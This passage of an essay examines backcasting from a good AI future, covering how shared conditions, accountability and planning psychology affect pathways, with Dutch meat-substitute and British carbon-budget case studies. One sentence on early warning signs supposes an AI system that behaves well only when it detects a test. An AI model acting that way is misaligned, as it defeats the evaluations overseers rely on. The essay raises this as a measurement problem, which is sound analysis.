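One pathway's chance of success is a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal, since another pathway might succeed if the first fails. If n pathways are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For pathways of the kind above, this probability is 33% with one pathway, 55% with two and 70% with three.

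Pathways to a good AI future are unlikely to be independent, because they share conditions. Suppose all three pathways share one of their five conditions, the absence of a catastrophe, and the other four are separate for each pathway. The chance of success is then 0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)³), or about 64%. Adding more pathways cannot raise it above 80%, because a catastrophe would end them all.

This makes the shared condition the best place for extra effort. Raising its chance from 80% to 90% would raise the chance of reaching the goal from 64% to 71%, while the same improvement in one of the separate conditions would raise it only to 65%. This comparison ignores how much effort each improvement takes. Improving the shared condition could well take more, but it would have to take several times as much to be the worse choice.

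Adding a pathway can lower the overall chance of success. Under the same assumptions, narrow tools and supervised agents together have a 52% chance of success. If adding work on general autonomous systems reduced the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 80% to 60%, the three pathways together would have only a 48% chance. Diversifying helps when pursuing one pathway doesn't make the others less likely to succeed, so a planner has to check for such effects.

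### Who has to act

A condition can have a date and a probability without anyone being responsible for meeting it. Hughes traces part of this problem to Robinson's procedure, which leaves policy to a separate step at the end. Many low-carbon scenarios have followed this template. They can show that a country could run on certain technologies in 2050 without identifying who would have to be persuaded to install them.

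Kishita and colleagues cite Josefin Wangel's 2011 study as one of the few systematic comparisons of backcasting work. Wangel examined how backcasting studies deal with social structure (the institutions, rules and habits that shape what people do) and agency (the capacity of people and organisations to act). The studies concentrated on what should change, especially in technology and the physical environment, and paid less attention to how the change would happen and who would bring it about.

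Some backcasters focus so much on the image of the future that they pay little attention to the route. Kishita and colleagues call a backcast goal-oriented if it concentrates on what the future would look like, and path-oriented if it concentrates on how to get there. Only one of their five example projects is path-oriented, a Japanese study of how the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 80% by 2050. Researchers did that study by computer simulation, without involving the people who would have to act.

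Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt, who worked on backcasting with companies and citizens in the Netherlands, address the gap with a "what, how and who" analysis. In Quist's five-step procedure, after participants have described the future they want, they ask what must change in technology, in culture and behaviour, and in institutions, then how people could bring about each change, and finally who would need to take part. On the supervised-agents pathway, one answer to "what" would be reviewers who understand an agent's experiments. Universities could train them, and developers could make agents keep readable records. The "who" would be those universities and developers, along with the ministry that pays for the training.

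Hughes wants scenario writers to go beyond naming actors and consider each one's motives and power, and to include the people using the scenario among the actors. Wack's team at Shell showed why motives and power both matter when it sorted oil-exporting countries by how much oil they had and how much reason they had to pump more of it. No country had plenty of both, so it was a mistake to expect any of them to supply the world's growing demand, even though several had enough oil.

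Many assignments in AI plans would fail the same test. A small country's regulator may want to restrain the developers of general systems but have no authority over them. A leading developer can delay its own release but may have little reason to while its competitors continue. When a plan assigns a condition to an actor that lacks the power or motive to meet it, the plan also requires someone to give the actor what it lacks, which is a further condition.

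Workshops often run out of time before they reach these questions. Van Vliet and Kok concede that theirs left too little time for responsibility, costs and implementation. Participants without government experience found it hard to write policy, and in Crimea they felt unsure because they knew little about the available policy instruments. Working backward was also unfamiliar. An organiser on the Narew, a river in Poland and Belarus, reported, "I had to remind people to work backwards". In the six places with questionnaires, 88% of participants gave the workshop at least four out of five, but only 69% rated the backcasts that highly for use in river basin management.

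Participants also argued over whether an item was an action or a milestone. The answer could depend only on wording, since "setting up education programmes" is an action and "education programmes set up" is a milestone. Van Vliet and Kok suggest that future workshops might drop the distinction. That would save time, but it would also remove a useful prompt to ask who will carry out each step, which a planner can overlook when writing only "programmes set up".

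### A full condition

Putting these requirements together, a full condition states four things:

1. what must hold;
2. by when, or before which event, or for how long;
3. who must act;
4. what would show that it has failed.

"Developers align AI by 2035" names an actor and a date, but it is too vague for anyone to tell in 2035 whether it has happened. A full condition for the supervised-agents pathway might be that by the start of 2032, when trials must begin, drug regulators can trace how an agent arrived at each treatment it proposes. To make this possible, developers supply complete records and health ministries pay for inspectors who can read them. The condition has failed if inspectors cannot explain the choice of treatment in, say, one in ten of the past projects they examine.

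The sign of failure should come early enough for people to respond. Shell's scenarios gave managers this kind of warning. Each described events to watch for, so a manager who saw one happen would know which scenario the company was in. Early signs are harder to find for alignment. A system that behaved well only when it detected a test would pass any test it recognised, so passing would be weak evidence that the condition held, though failing would still clearly show that it did not.

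Planners would need to agree on an early sign that the condition common to all three medical pathways is failing, because once the catastrophe happens it is too late to respond. If the plan relies on restraint, for example, developers could agree never to release a general system until outside examiners had tested it for an agreed period. The first release without such a test would show that restraint had failed, perhaps while governments still had time to shut the system down.

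## How working backward affects planners' judgement

Planners can set dates and assign responsibility only for the conditions they have noticed. Psychologists have tested whether planning backward changes what people notice, how confident they feel and how hard they work. Most participants planned alone for exams, job interviews or household projects, so the results apply to backcasting only by analogy.

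### Later dates, but not always more obstacles

People tend to expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know similar tasks took longer. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin tested whether planning in reverse would correct it in *Backward planning* (2016). They randomly assigned participants to list the steps of their task from last to first, from first to last, or in no specified order. Everyone then predicted when they would finish.

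Participants in the first two experiments imagined having six hours to get ready for a dinner date, or two weeks to write a 12-page paper, with a bonus for each day they handed it in early. In the other two, participants chose a real project of their own with a firm deadline, such as an essay or a bathroom renovation. The table shows how long before the deadline they expected to finish, on average.

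| Task | Participants | Backward | Forward | No set order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner date | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 12-page paper | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Own project | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Own project | 187 adults recruited online | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

The backward planners left themselves less time to spare in all four experiments. The average difference was 0.39 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as small to medium.

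In the fourth experiment, Wiese and colleagues asked participants two weeks later when they had finished. Among the 125 who had completed their projects, backward planners had expected to finish 2.8 days early and finished 2.6 days early, while forward planners had expected to finish 3.9 days early and finished 2.0 days early. Wiese and colleagues attribute backward planners' greater accuracy to more cautious predictions, but their averages suggest that caution explains only about half of the improvement. Backward planners predicted finishing about 0.7 days later than everyone else and actually finished about 0.7 days earlier. With some 40 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant, though the gain in accuracy was. The comparison also leaves out 36 people who replied but had not finished, and they may have been the most overoptimistic.

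The results for obstacles matter more for backcasting but are weaker. Backward planners thought problems more likely when preparing for the imaginary date, and expected more difficulty in sticking to their plan for the imaginary paper. With real projects, planning direction made no reliable difference to the obstacles people anticipated. Wiese and colleagues report a pooled effect on obstacles of 0.33 standard deviations. This is probably too high, because their table of effect sizes gives almost exactly the same figures for the fourth experiment as for the first. The means they report for the fourth experiment imply an effect of about 0.19 instead of 0.43, which would lower the pooled effect to about 0.27. The same recalculation hardly changes the effect on predicted finishing times.

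Backward planners might therefore have given later dates because of anchoring, which is unrelated to obstacles. Anchoring is the tendency to adjust an estimate too little from the first figure considered, and backward planners start by thinking about the deadline. Wiese and colleagues doubt that anchoring explains everything, since backward planners also reported more new insights and, when the experiments were pooled, listed more steps. But in the two experiments on real projects, backward planners did not list reliably more steps, and they reported more new insights in only one. Anchoring remains a plausible explanation for the later dates in these two experiments, whose tasks were most like actual planning.

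### Motivation and the expectation of success

A plan also affects how much people want to carry it out. In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) compared students who planned forward with students who planned backward. The five studies involved about 300 students, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*. The goals included passing exams and doing well in job interviews. In one experiment with 53 participants, students rated their motivation on a seven-point scale by answering questions such as how much effort they would put into studying (Education Week, 2018).

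Backward planners were more motivated than forward planners, felt less time pressure and had higher expectations of reaching their goals. They also performed better on tasks relevant to the goal. *Trying to Get Ahead?*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, which published the research, reports that the direction of planning made no difference for simple goals. For complex goals, backward planners saw the necessary steps more clearly and followed their original plans.

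The two teams' results are compatible, since a student can expect to finish an essay later and still be more confident of finishing it. The explanations are harder to reconcile. Wiese and colleagues thought that working backward would interrupt the smooth path to success people usually imagine, and so bring obstacles to mind. The Association for Psychological Science suggests that backward planners may be confident because they start by assuming success, whereas forward planners have to think through what might stop them. If the second explanation is right, a backcast could encourage its participants while making them less alert to what might go wrong.

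A later experiment gives this worry some support. In *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Ünlü (2024) had participants plan an event either one month or six months away. Backward planners again had higher expectations of success and felt less time pressure, particularly when the event was six months away. But their plans were no clearer to them than forward planners' plans, and forward planners found planning easier. This is a single thesis about one kind of task, but it is a partial replication of Park and colleagues, and it did not reproduce the gain in clarity, which is the benefit backcasters most need.

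Boulton (2019), in *Started from the future now we're here*, tested something closer to backcasting. In three studies, undergraduates described an ideal future self, in the near or distant future, and then planned a route to it forward or backward. Boulton found some evidence that planning backward increased motivation for near-term visions, but none that it did so for long-term ones. It did not make either future feel closer. In the third study, the motivating effect on near-term visions seemed to come from plans whose steps depended on one another. This is encouraging for backcasting, because each condition it derives is there to make a later step possible. But the results were inconsistent enough that Boulton warned practitioners against overselling such exercises.

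Backward planners may also have more ideas. Ünlü describes a 1994 study by Rollier and Turner in which people who looked back from an imagined future produced more ideas than those who looked ahead, but not clearly better ones. A workshop that measures its progress by the number of conditions it lists could therefore overestimate it. The wording of a goal also matters. The handbook chapter *Two Routes to Self-Regulation of Motivation* (2023) cites research by Locke and Latham showing that people are more likely to attain challenging goals when the goals are specific than when they amount to "do your best". On that evidence, "maximise R&D effort", an objective in the solar-roof backcast, would be a poorly worded condition even for people who intended to meet it.

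### Imagining success and imagining failure

Imagining a desirable future can be so pleasant that it makes people less willing to work for it. The John Templeton Foundation's *Great Expectations*, an overview of research on how people think about the future, describes a study in which people with more positive fantasies about losing weight later lost less. One explanation is that they had already enjoyed some of the reward. But people with more positive fantasies may differ from others in many ways, so this correlation is not strong evidence that the fantasies caused them to lose less weight.

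The usual remedy is mental contrasting, in which people imagine the outcome they want and then compare it with their present situation, including any obstacles. Walck-Shannon, Rowell and colleagues (2024), in *A Study Planning Exercise Associated with Decreased Distraction Levels*, tried this with introductory biology students. The students set a goal for their next exam, contrasted a good result with their present situation and identified an obstacle. Those who did the exercise reported less distraction while studying, but they also reflected on their exams as part of the programme, so mental contrasting may not explain the whole difference.

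A backcast can include this contrast or omit it. Zealand's planners included it when they compared their self-sufficient region with projected demand. A workshop that describes life after most diseases are cured, but runs out of time to ask what the cures required, has produced only the fantasy. The order may matter too. According to Ünlü, Park and colleagues expected people to lose the motivational benefit if they thought about present problems before the goal, as forward planners do.

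Mental contrasting can also weaken commitment, because it helps people recognise which goals are out of reach and put their effort elsewhere. This is useful to a student choosing between courses. But in a workshop on AI, the obstacle may be a race between companies that nobody present can stop. A participant who sees this clearly might reasonably lose interest in the goal, even though the desirable future still requires it.

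Planners can also imagine that their project has failed and ask why, an exercise known as a premortem. Psychologists recommend it as a cure for overconfidence. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), a conference poster, compared premortems with "preparades", in which people imagine success and explain it. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. They listed at least two reasons for the imagined outcome, and then had a chance to improve their results.

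People who imagined failure were less confident than people who imagined success. This suggests that a backcast, which also starts from success, is the riskier choice for a group that is already overconfident, although the comparison alone does not show whether imagining failure lowered confidence or imagining success raised it. But participants in the premortem put more of the blame for their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to take action. AI developers might similarly blame an imagined catastrophe on their competitors' recklessness. They would then have identified a condition, restraint by others, but no action to take themselves.

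Exercises of this kind treat the outcome as both past and certain, as when a planner writes "it is 2045 and deaths have halved". If only the certainty affects judgement, the planner could get the same effect by writing "deaths will certainly have halved by 2045", and working backward would add little. Gandhi's comparison does not test this, because both groups explained an outcome they had imagined as certain. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* describes seemingly contradictory findings from other research on how people explain past and future outcomes, and tries to reconcile them by looking at how stable people think the causes are.

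### How a pathway can show its conditions and still raise confidence

Once people know how something turned out, they find it hard to remember how uncertain it was. This is called hindsight bias, and *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 scholarly papers on it. In a classic experiment, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), people who received a report of an event's outcome judged that outcome to have been more likely, whether or not the report was true. The report also changed which facts about the event seemed relevant to them.

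The bias may be weaker in backcasting, because participants know that the future they are explaining has not happened. But the exercise asks them to reason as if it had, and to look for the facts that would explain it. Suppose a group assumes that AI has halved deaths from infectious disease by 2045. Recent progress in predicting protein shapes will seem highly relevant to them, but they may not mention how many years health services took to deliver earlier vaccines.

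Detail can mislead people in a further way. Consider two predictions:

- Deaths from infectious disease halve by 2045.
- Drug regulators learn to trace the work of AI agents by 2032, new vaccines win approval by 2039, and deaths from infectious disease halve by 2045.

The second prediction cannot be more likely than the first, because the first comes true whenever the second does. But people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The added events seem to explain the result, which makes it easier to picture. The second prediction adds two conditions, and each lowers the chance that the whole pathway succeeds. Readers may still become more confident that deaths will halve.

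Research on everyday plans suggests the same. Wiese and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Buehler and Griffin as evidence that asking people for a detailed, concrete plan can make their predictions more optimistic. Breaking a task into parts sometimes makes predictions more realistic, but it seems to help less when the task is far in the future. It also seems to help less when the parts look easy, as *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) found. Pointing out obstacles doesn't always change people's predictions either. Wiese and colleagues suspect that people who want to finish early find reasons to dismiss them.

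A planner can notice a condition without doubting that someone will meet it. In promises about AI, that confidence may make conditions easier to leave out when people repeat the promise. If a pathway presents the alignment of general systems by 2029 as one more scheduled step, a journalist may cut it as background detail. The condition would be much harder to cut if readers thought it could fail, because leaving it out would obviously change the claim.

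One possible remedy is to have people explain how things could have gone differently. Roese and Vohs recommend this against hindsight bias, and the Kellogg School of Management (2012) says it works in at least some cases. A backcasting group could write a second story, running to 2045, in which regulators never learn to trace the agents' work. The evidence is mixed here too. In one study that Wiese and colleagues cite, people who wrote scenarios that departed from their original plans did not change their predictions. A group might still find the second story worth writing, because it gives readers a reason to keep the condition even if the writers remain optimistic.

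### From a student's essay to a group's plan

Backcasting differs from these experiments in ways that could change the results. In 2016, Wiese and colleagues said it was still unknown whether backward planning would work in groups. A group may include someone who objects to a doubtful step, but its members can also talk one another into confidence. The experiments also changed little except the order in which people listed their steps. Project managers who plan backward sometimes calculate the latest date each step can start, as in the vaccine schedule. That might make delays more obvious than reversing a list does, but Wiese and colleagues left that question for later research.

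They also suggested that backward planning might help most with distant projects, because people picture those in the least detail. Boulton's results for long-term visions don't support this, although they concern motivation, not accuracy. In both cases, "long term" means a much shorter period than Robinson had in mind. Motivated students study more and can carry out nearly every step in a study plan, whereas participants in an AI workshop mostly depend on companies and governments that never joined the exercise, so even motivated participants may have no step to carry out.

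The researchers measured predicted dates, motivation, confidence and performance. The largest gap is that they did not test whether people who describe the goal to someone else a month later still mention what it depends on. A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Some groups would work backward from a future in which AI had halved deaths from infectious disease, and others would write a story forward from the present to the same future. A month later, each participant would summarise that future in a hundred words for a newspaper, and the researchers would count the conditions still mentioned. They could then give each summary to a stranger to shorten, and count again.

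## What became of the conditions in sustainability and climate policy

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what governments, companies and researchers did after someone wrote the conditions down. Environmental policy has left several long records. A Dutch programme of the 1990s worked backward from a future in which other foods had replaced much of the country's meat, drew up a list of steps, and then ended. The British Parliament turned a 2050 target into a series of legal limits on emissions. Climate modellers calculated how much carbon dioxide people would have to remove from the air to meet the world's temperature goals, although nobody had committed to removing it.

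### A Dutch plan to replace meat

In the early 1990s, officials at the Dutch environment ministry asked how much cleaner technology would have to become over the next fifty years. They used a formula known as IPAT:

environmental impact = population × wealth per person × impact per unit of wealth

Quist reports that the officials assumed population would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 and wealth by a factor of 4 to 8, and aimed to keep total environmental impact the same or halve it. Impact per unit of wealth would then have to fall by a factor of 6 (1.5 × 4) on the lowest assumptions and 32 (2 × 8 × 2) on the highest. The officials put the range at 10 to 30 and took 20 as a rough goal. If they meant growth in total output, as the GDP growth rates in Quist's account suggest, it already included population growth, and the range should have been 4 to 16. Leo Jansen, the first director of the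 programme that followed, told Quist that "factor 20" was partly a metaphor.

The ministry's existing policies were expected to bring an improvement of only two to five times, so in January 1993 it started the Sustainable Technology Development programme, with the support of four other ministries and a small office outside the government. The programme ran fifteen backcasting projects, on subjects such as hydrogen fuel cells, underground freight and washing clothes. Its staff wanted to show that factor 20 technologies were feasible and to persuade companies and researchers to start work on them.

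One of the projects concerned meat. Dutch livestock farming polluted soil and water with manure, and it used a lot of energy and a lot of land for fodder, some of it abroad. The organisers proposed to develop protein foods from non-animal sources that consumers would like as much as meat and that would do a twentieth of the damage. Some members of the National Council for Agricultural Research, which advised on the subject, firmly opposed the idea and wanted to study how to make livestock farming more profitable. They accepted it after long discussions and a change of name from "alternative protein sources" to the more neutral "Novel Protein Foods".

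In 1993, consultants listed fifteen categories of technology, from soy products already on sale to meat grown from animal tissue. Between 1994 and 1996, nine research groups narrowed the list. They dropped tissue-grown meat early because it needed too much energy and had hardly begun to develop, and finished with seven foods made from sources such as peas, lupins and moulds. They estimated that these would do 10 to 30 times less environmental damage than pork. Three ministries paid for the work, with contributions from Unilever and the biotechnology company Gist-brocades.

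The end state became more precise as the project went on. By 2035, Novel Protein Foods would replace 40% of the meat that Dutch people ate, with a milestone of 5% by 2005. The 40% came from a forecast that processed products, such as sausages, minced meat and the meat in ready meals, would grow to about 75% of the market while plain cuts shrank from 55% to 25%. The researchers judged that the new foods could take none of the market for steaks but half of the processed segment, which is 37.5% of the whole market, or nearly 40%.

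Reaching 40% would have fallen far short of factor 20. If people kept eating the same total amount and all meat did as much damage as pork, replacing 40% of the meat with foods that did a twentieth of the damage would leave 0.6 + 0.4/20 = 62% of the original damage, a 1.6-fold improvement. The ministry's calculation was about meeting whole human needs, but the project applied its result to individual products.

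The project team worked backward fairly late, after elaborating the vision, and drew two routes from it to the present. Quist finds it hard to tell in hindsight which steps came from working backward and which from ordinary forward planning. The resulting agenda had seven groups of activities. Six covered informing the public, training professionals, consumer research, fundamental research, product development, and reducing the impact of growing the crops. The seventh covered regulation and social measures to help the new sector grow and the meat sector shrink.

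Environmental groups were among those who attended the project's three consumer workshops, and some participants wanted to discuss eating less meat and challenging the meat industry. The project's fixed objectives excluded these topics, so its researchers could compare foods with each other but not with a pathway in which people simply ate less protein.

### What was left of the plan after eight years

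Quist traced what happened next through documents and interviews, most of them about eight years after the project team disbanded in August 1996. He did the same for two other Dutch backcasting projects, looking for effects after five to ten years. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt later published the research in a journal as *The impact and spinn-off of participatory backcasting* (2011).

The research part of the agenda did best. From 1999 to 2004, a programme called Profetas involved nearly 50 people in fifteen research projects and cost about €1.5 million. Its subject was chosen partly through personal contacts. When the national research council wanted to fund a multidisciplinary programme on the environment in 1995, the chair of the Sustainable Technology Development programme was in the small group that discussed topics. Companies also took an interest. DSM, which had bought Gist-brocades,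 developed a food ingredient from mould protein, and a caterer tested meat alternatives in its canteens. In 2005 the dairy company Campina launched a meat substitute made from milk and spent €3 million on marketing it, though Quist could not confirm that the project had influenced this product.

Profetas abandoned the goal of replacing 40% of Dutch meat. Its researchers concentrated on a single crop, the green pea, and widened the question to the world's protein supply. Other organisations also took the parts of the vision that suited them. Companies saw a market for new products, the environment ministry saw a reason to promote vegetarian food in the short term, and animal welfare groups saw a step toward a society without meat. They all still expected protein from sources other than meat to matter more in future diets.

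Quist suggests that such adjustments may be necessary for a vision to spread. But of the four parts of a full condition, this one kept only a vague version of what must hold. It lost its quantity and deadline, so nobody could have told whether it was failing. The deadline had never been very firm, since a lecture at TU Delft (2007) places the 40% in 2040 instead of 2035. Participants had not widely accepted the 40% figure either, although most thought 5% would be easy.

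Sales of meat alternatives grew by 10 to 15% a year, but their market share was still below 5% after the 2005 milestone had passed. By then the project team had been gone for nine years. The long-term goal of 40% was still possible on paper, since going from 5% to 40% in thirty years requires market share to grow by about 7% a year. Profetas had dropped that goal, although no one had shown that it was impossible.

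The part of the agenda that depended most on government did worst. None of the follow-up activities in Quist's inventory was meant to shrink the meat sector. The agriculture ministry had given Profetas 400,000 guilders, but then decided to leave the new foods to the market, partly because officials had realised that these foods might compete with meat. The environment ministry was more supportive, but in 2001 it handed food policy to the agriculture ministry, which had the most reason to drop the condition that the meat sector shrink. Then a price war between supermarkets made meat very cheap, and DSM postponed the launch of its ingredient.

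Spakman, Blom and colleagues, who worked for a Dutch government institute, noted that there were many visions of long transitions but no practical guide to assessing how a transition was progressing. They used Novel Protein Foods to test ways of doing this.

The other two projects in Quist's study had quite different results. One, on sustainable food in the household, ran from 1998 to 2000 and produced three visions. Funders rejected its organisers' application for money to continue, and the visions faded away. The other looked for ways to combine farming with nature conservation, recreation and water management in the countryside around Winterswijk. It led to a programme worth €5–10 million with 50 to 100 participants, and planners wrote some of its principles into a regional spatial plan.

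Quist attributes the difference to several features of the projects that did well. Senior people in the participating organisations protected these projects, and enthusiasts promoted them among their own contacts. Participants contributed money or research time as well as attending meetings. The organisers worked toward a single vision and cared about what would happen afterwards, and a few key participants had a strong influence. Giving everyone a large say was not enough, since participants in the household project had a great deal of influence over its visions and almost nothing came of them.

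These explanations rest on three projects, and the household project differed from the others in several of the listed respects at once, so the study cannot show which differences mattered. Quist had been a junior member of the protein project's team and had carried out the Dutch part of the household study, which gave him good access but meant he was not an outsider. More importantly, he measured success by activities, participants and money, so the protein project did well by his standard even though its quantified goal had disappeared.

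### Britain's carbon budgets

Britain put its end state into law with the Climate Change Act 2008, which requires the responsible minister to ensure that the country's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 are at least a given percentage below their 1990 level. The draft bill had proposed 60%, but Parliament chose 80% and in 2019 replaced it with 100%, or net zero. The government must also set carbon budgets for the years leading up to 2050, each of which limits total emissions over five years. It has to set each budget about twelve years before it begins and then publish policies for staying within it.

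The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that recommends the level of each budget. It must report to Parliament every year on progress in reducing emissions, and the government has to reply. Zealand's planners lacked the authority to set up anything similar.

One condition in the government's plan is that homes replace their gas boilers with electric heat pumps at a certain rate, and the plan counts the emissions this will save. If installations fall behind, ministers must speed them up, find the saving elsewhere, or exceed the emissions limit that the government has a duty to meet. The Committee tracks heat pump sales and installations as well as emissions, so it can report a delay years before the budget period ends.

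The latest assessment is the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), laid before Parliament in June. British emissions fell by 1.8% in 2025 and are now half their 1990 level. The country met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and is well on the way to meeting the fourth. But it is not on course to meet its pledge under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by at least 68% by 2030. The Committee sorted the required cuts by the quality of the plans behind them.

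| State of the plans | Share of the cuts required by 2030 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 44% | Continued growth of renewable power and electric vehicles |
| Some risks | 15% | Cleaner lorries, peatland restoration |
| Significant risks | 19% | Low-carbon heating in homes beyond existing grants, farming |
| Insufficient | 4% | Heating in public buildings and low-income homes |
| Missing from the government's plan | 17% | Could come from faster sales of electric vehicles and heat pumps |

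The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. If the policies in the top two rows are the only ones that succeed, emissions will fall by 60% instead of 68%. Emissions would have to fall almost twice as fast to meet the pledge.

Successive plans also show where a government has weakened a condition. The current plan, published in October 2025, projects slower emissions cuts from road transport and buildings than its predecessor. The Climate Change Committee attributes this partly to slow progress and partly to reduced ambition. The government has closed a scheme for public buildings and another that paid for about a third of the heat pumps fitted in existing homes over the last three years. The Committee warns that installations could fall significantly this year unless the government replaces the latter.

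The duty has also given outsiders a way to object. In 2022 Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project took the government to court over its net zero strategy. The policies officials could quantify added up to only about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, which covers 2033 to 2037, and ministers had not told Parliament. The High Court ruled that this breached the Act. The government wrote a new plan, but in 2024 the court ruled against that one too, because the minister had assumed, without adequate grounds, that every policy would deliver all its planned emissions cuts. In effect, the judges required the government to consider how likely its conditions were to hold.

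Planners have to derive the milestones again whenever they change the end state, because meeting the old ones can give false comfort. The British government set its fourth and fifth carbon budgets when the target for 2050 was still an 80% cut in emissions. Parliament later changed the target to net zero but left those budgets as they were. The Climate Change Committee finds credible policies for meeting the fifth budget, but says Britain must cut emissions by more than both budgets require if it is to reach net zero. A government could therefore keep within its legal limits until 2032 and still leave its successors with an almost impossible task.

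The Act has partly corrected the Royal Commission's omission of international aviation from its 60% target. Emissions from international flights now count toward the sixth budget, though not toward the 2030 pledge. The government intends to offset these emissions with carbon credits from abroad, a plan the Committee rates as insufficient.

The Committee can expose a gap, but it can only advise on closing it, and the 2030 pledge is an international commitment rather than one of the Act's budgets. People do notice the Committee's findings, though. The campaign group Zero Hour's *A Breakdown of the 2026 Climate Change Committee’s Emissions Report* (2026) called the verdict "damning" in the week it appeared. The Aldersgate Group's *Reaction* (2026) came out the same day and described a critical moment for the country's move to net zero.

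Parliament can also repeal the Act. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do so if her party won the next election, although a Conservative government had introduced the net zero target. Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero. The Act was still in force in June 2026, when the Committee reported under it. To drop the conditions by repeal, a government would have to say so publicly and win a vote, whereas the Dutch agriculture ministry only had to stop its funding.

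The most uncertain part of the British plan is its reliance on engineered removals, which take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it, usually underground. The government expects them to provide 17% of its emission reductions between 2031 and 2037. According to the Climate Change Committee, the plan does not explain in detail how this will happen. The Committee wants a strategy for expanding removals, a way to monitor progress, and contingency plans. Engineered removals have been a condition of modelled global pathways for much longer.

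### Carbon removal in the climate models

Economists and engineers use integrated assessment models to study how the world could limit warming. These models combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate. The modeller sets a limit, such as 1.5 °C or 2 °C of warming, and the computer searches for the cheapest mix of technologies that keeps warming within it. Like a backcast, this method starts from the goal, although the computer solves for all the years together instead of stepping back from the last one.

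Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long, a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions:

total emissions − total removals ≤ carbon budget

This budget covers the whole world and all time, unlike the five-year budgets in British law. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that from the start of 2020 the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. The world was then emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fell in a straight line, they would have to reach zero within 25 years, since 40 × 25 / 2 = 500. If they took 50 years, they would total 1,000 billion tonnes, and people would have to remove the extra 500 billion from the air. The temperature might rise above the limit before coming down again, which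 modellers call overshoot.

These models usually discount future spending, often at around 5% a year, which favours the slower route. At that rate, $200 spent in fifty years counts as about $17 today, so removing a tonne at that price then appears cheaper than avoiding a tonne now for $20. The cheapest pathway therefore delays some emissions cuts. The modeller decides beforehand which removal methods will be available, what they will cost and how fast they can grow. In the terms used earlier, the model derives how much removal the goal requires, but the availability of removal is a stipulated condition.

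Most pathways relied on planting forests and on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), in which plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and equipment captures the gas and stores it underground. In *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (2018), the IPCC reported that all the pathways with little or no overshoot involved removing between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. In the report's four illustrative pathways, the amount removed by BECCS ranged from zero to almost 1,200 billion tonnes.

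Actual removal is much smaller. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024), a report by an international group of researchers, put it at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Nearly all of that came from forests and other long-established uses of land. Newer methods, including BECCS, removed about 1.3 million tonnes a year. The middle-of-the-road pathway among the IPCC's four illustrations used BECCS to remove 414 billion tonnes, an average of about 6 billion tonnes a year over seventy years. That is more than 4,000 times the yearly removal from all the newer methods combined.

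Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters made the best-known criticism in "The Trouble with Negative Emissions" (*Science*, 2016), ten months after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. They thought few policy-makers, and not even all academics, understood how much carbon dioxide removal the models assumed. Governments had embraced the temperature goals, but hardly any were preparing for removal on that scale. If the technology then failed, the world would be left with the warming from its delayed emissions cuts. Anderson and Peters favoured further research on removal, but wanted governments to plan their cuts as if it would not work at scale.

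In *Nature Climate Change* (2020), Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson extended the criticism to climate policy since the 1990s. They argued that governments had repeatedly changed how they expressed climate targets, from percentage cuts to atmospheric concentrations and later to temperatures. Each change came with new models and a newly promised technology, such as carbon capture at power stations and then BECCS. Each promise made the latest target look attainable and reduced the pressure to act immediately. When the technology did not arrive on time, another promise took its place.

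This history fits the record of missed targets, but it cannot show that governments would have cut emissions faster without the promises. Ministers had other reasons to wait, such as not wanting to raise the price of petrol. The narrower point, that governments adopted the target but paid little attention to what it required, depends less on motives because it needs only a comparison of the carbon removal in the pathways with that in national plans.

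Modellers can reply that they published their assumptions, and that the IPCC's summary for policy-makers stated how much BECCS each of its four illustrative pathways used. They also offered alternatives. One of the four pathways used no BECCS because people in it needed much less energy. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues (2018) showed that electrification, lower emissions of other greenhouse gases and changes in how people live could greatly reduce, but not eliminate, the need for carbon dioxide removal. Joeri Rogelj and colleagues (2019) accepted part of the criticism, noting that many earlier pathways had aimed at a temperature in 2100, which encouraged overshoot followed by removal. They proposed that modellers limit the peak temperature instead and explicitly choose how much carbon dioxide to remove afterwards.

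The modellers stated the condition, and any official who read the summary could have found it, but publishing an assumption does not make anyone responsible for meeting it. A government could cite a pathway to 1.5 °C in support of its target without taking on any of the carbon removal in that pathway. The low-removal pathways have the same weakness. One of van Vuuren's assumes that people eat less meat, and the Dutch had already found it hard to get a ministry to take responsibility for that.

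### Who had to answer for a dropped condition

In all these records, somebody started from an end state and worked out what it required. The records differ in what happened to those requirements afterwards.

| | Where the condition stood | Who was responsible for it | Who noticed when it slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel Protein Foods | In the vision and agenda of a temporary project | No one, once the project team had disbanded | A researcher, about eight years later |
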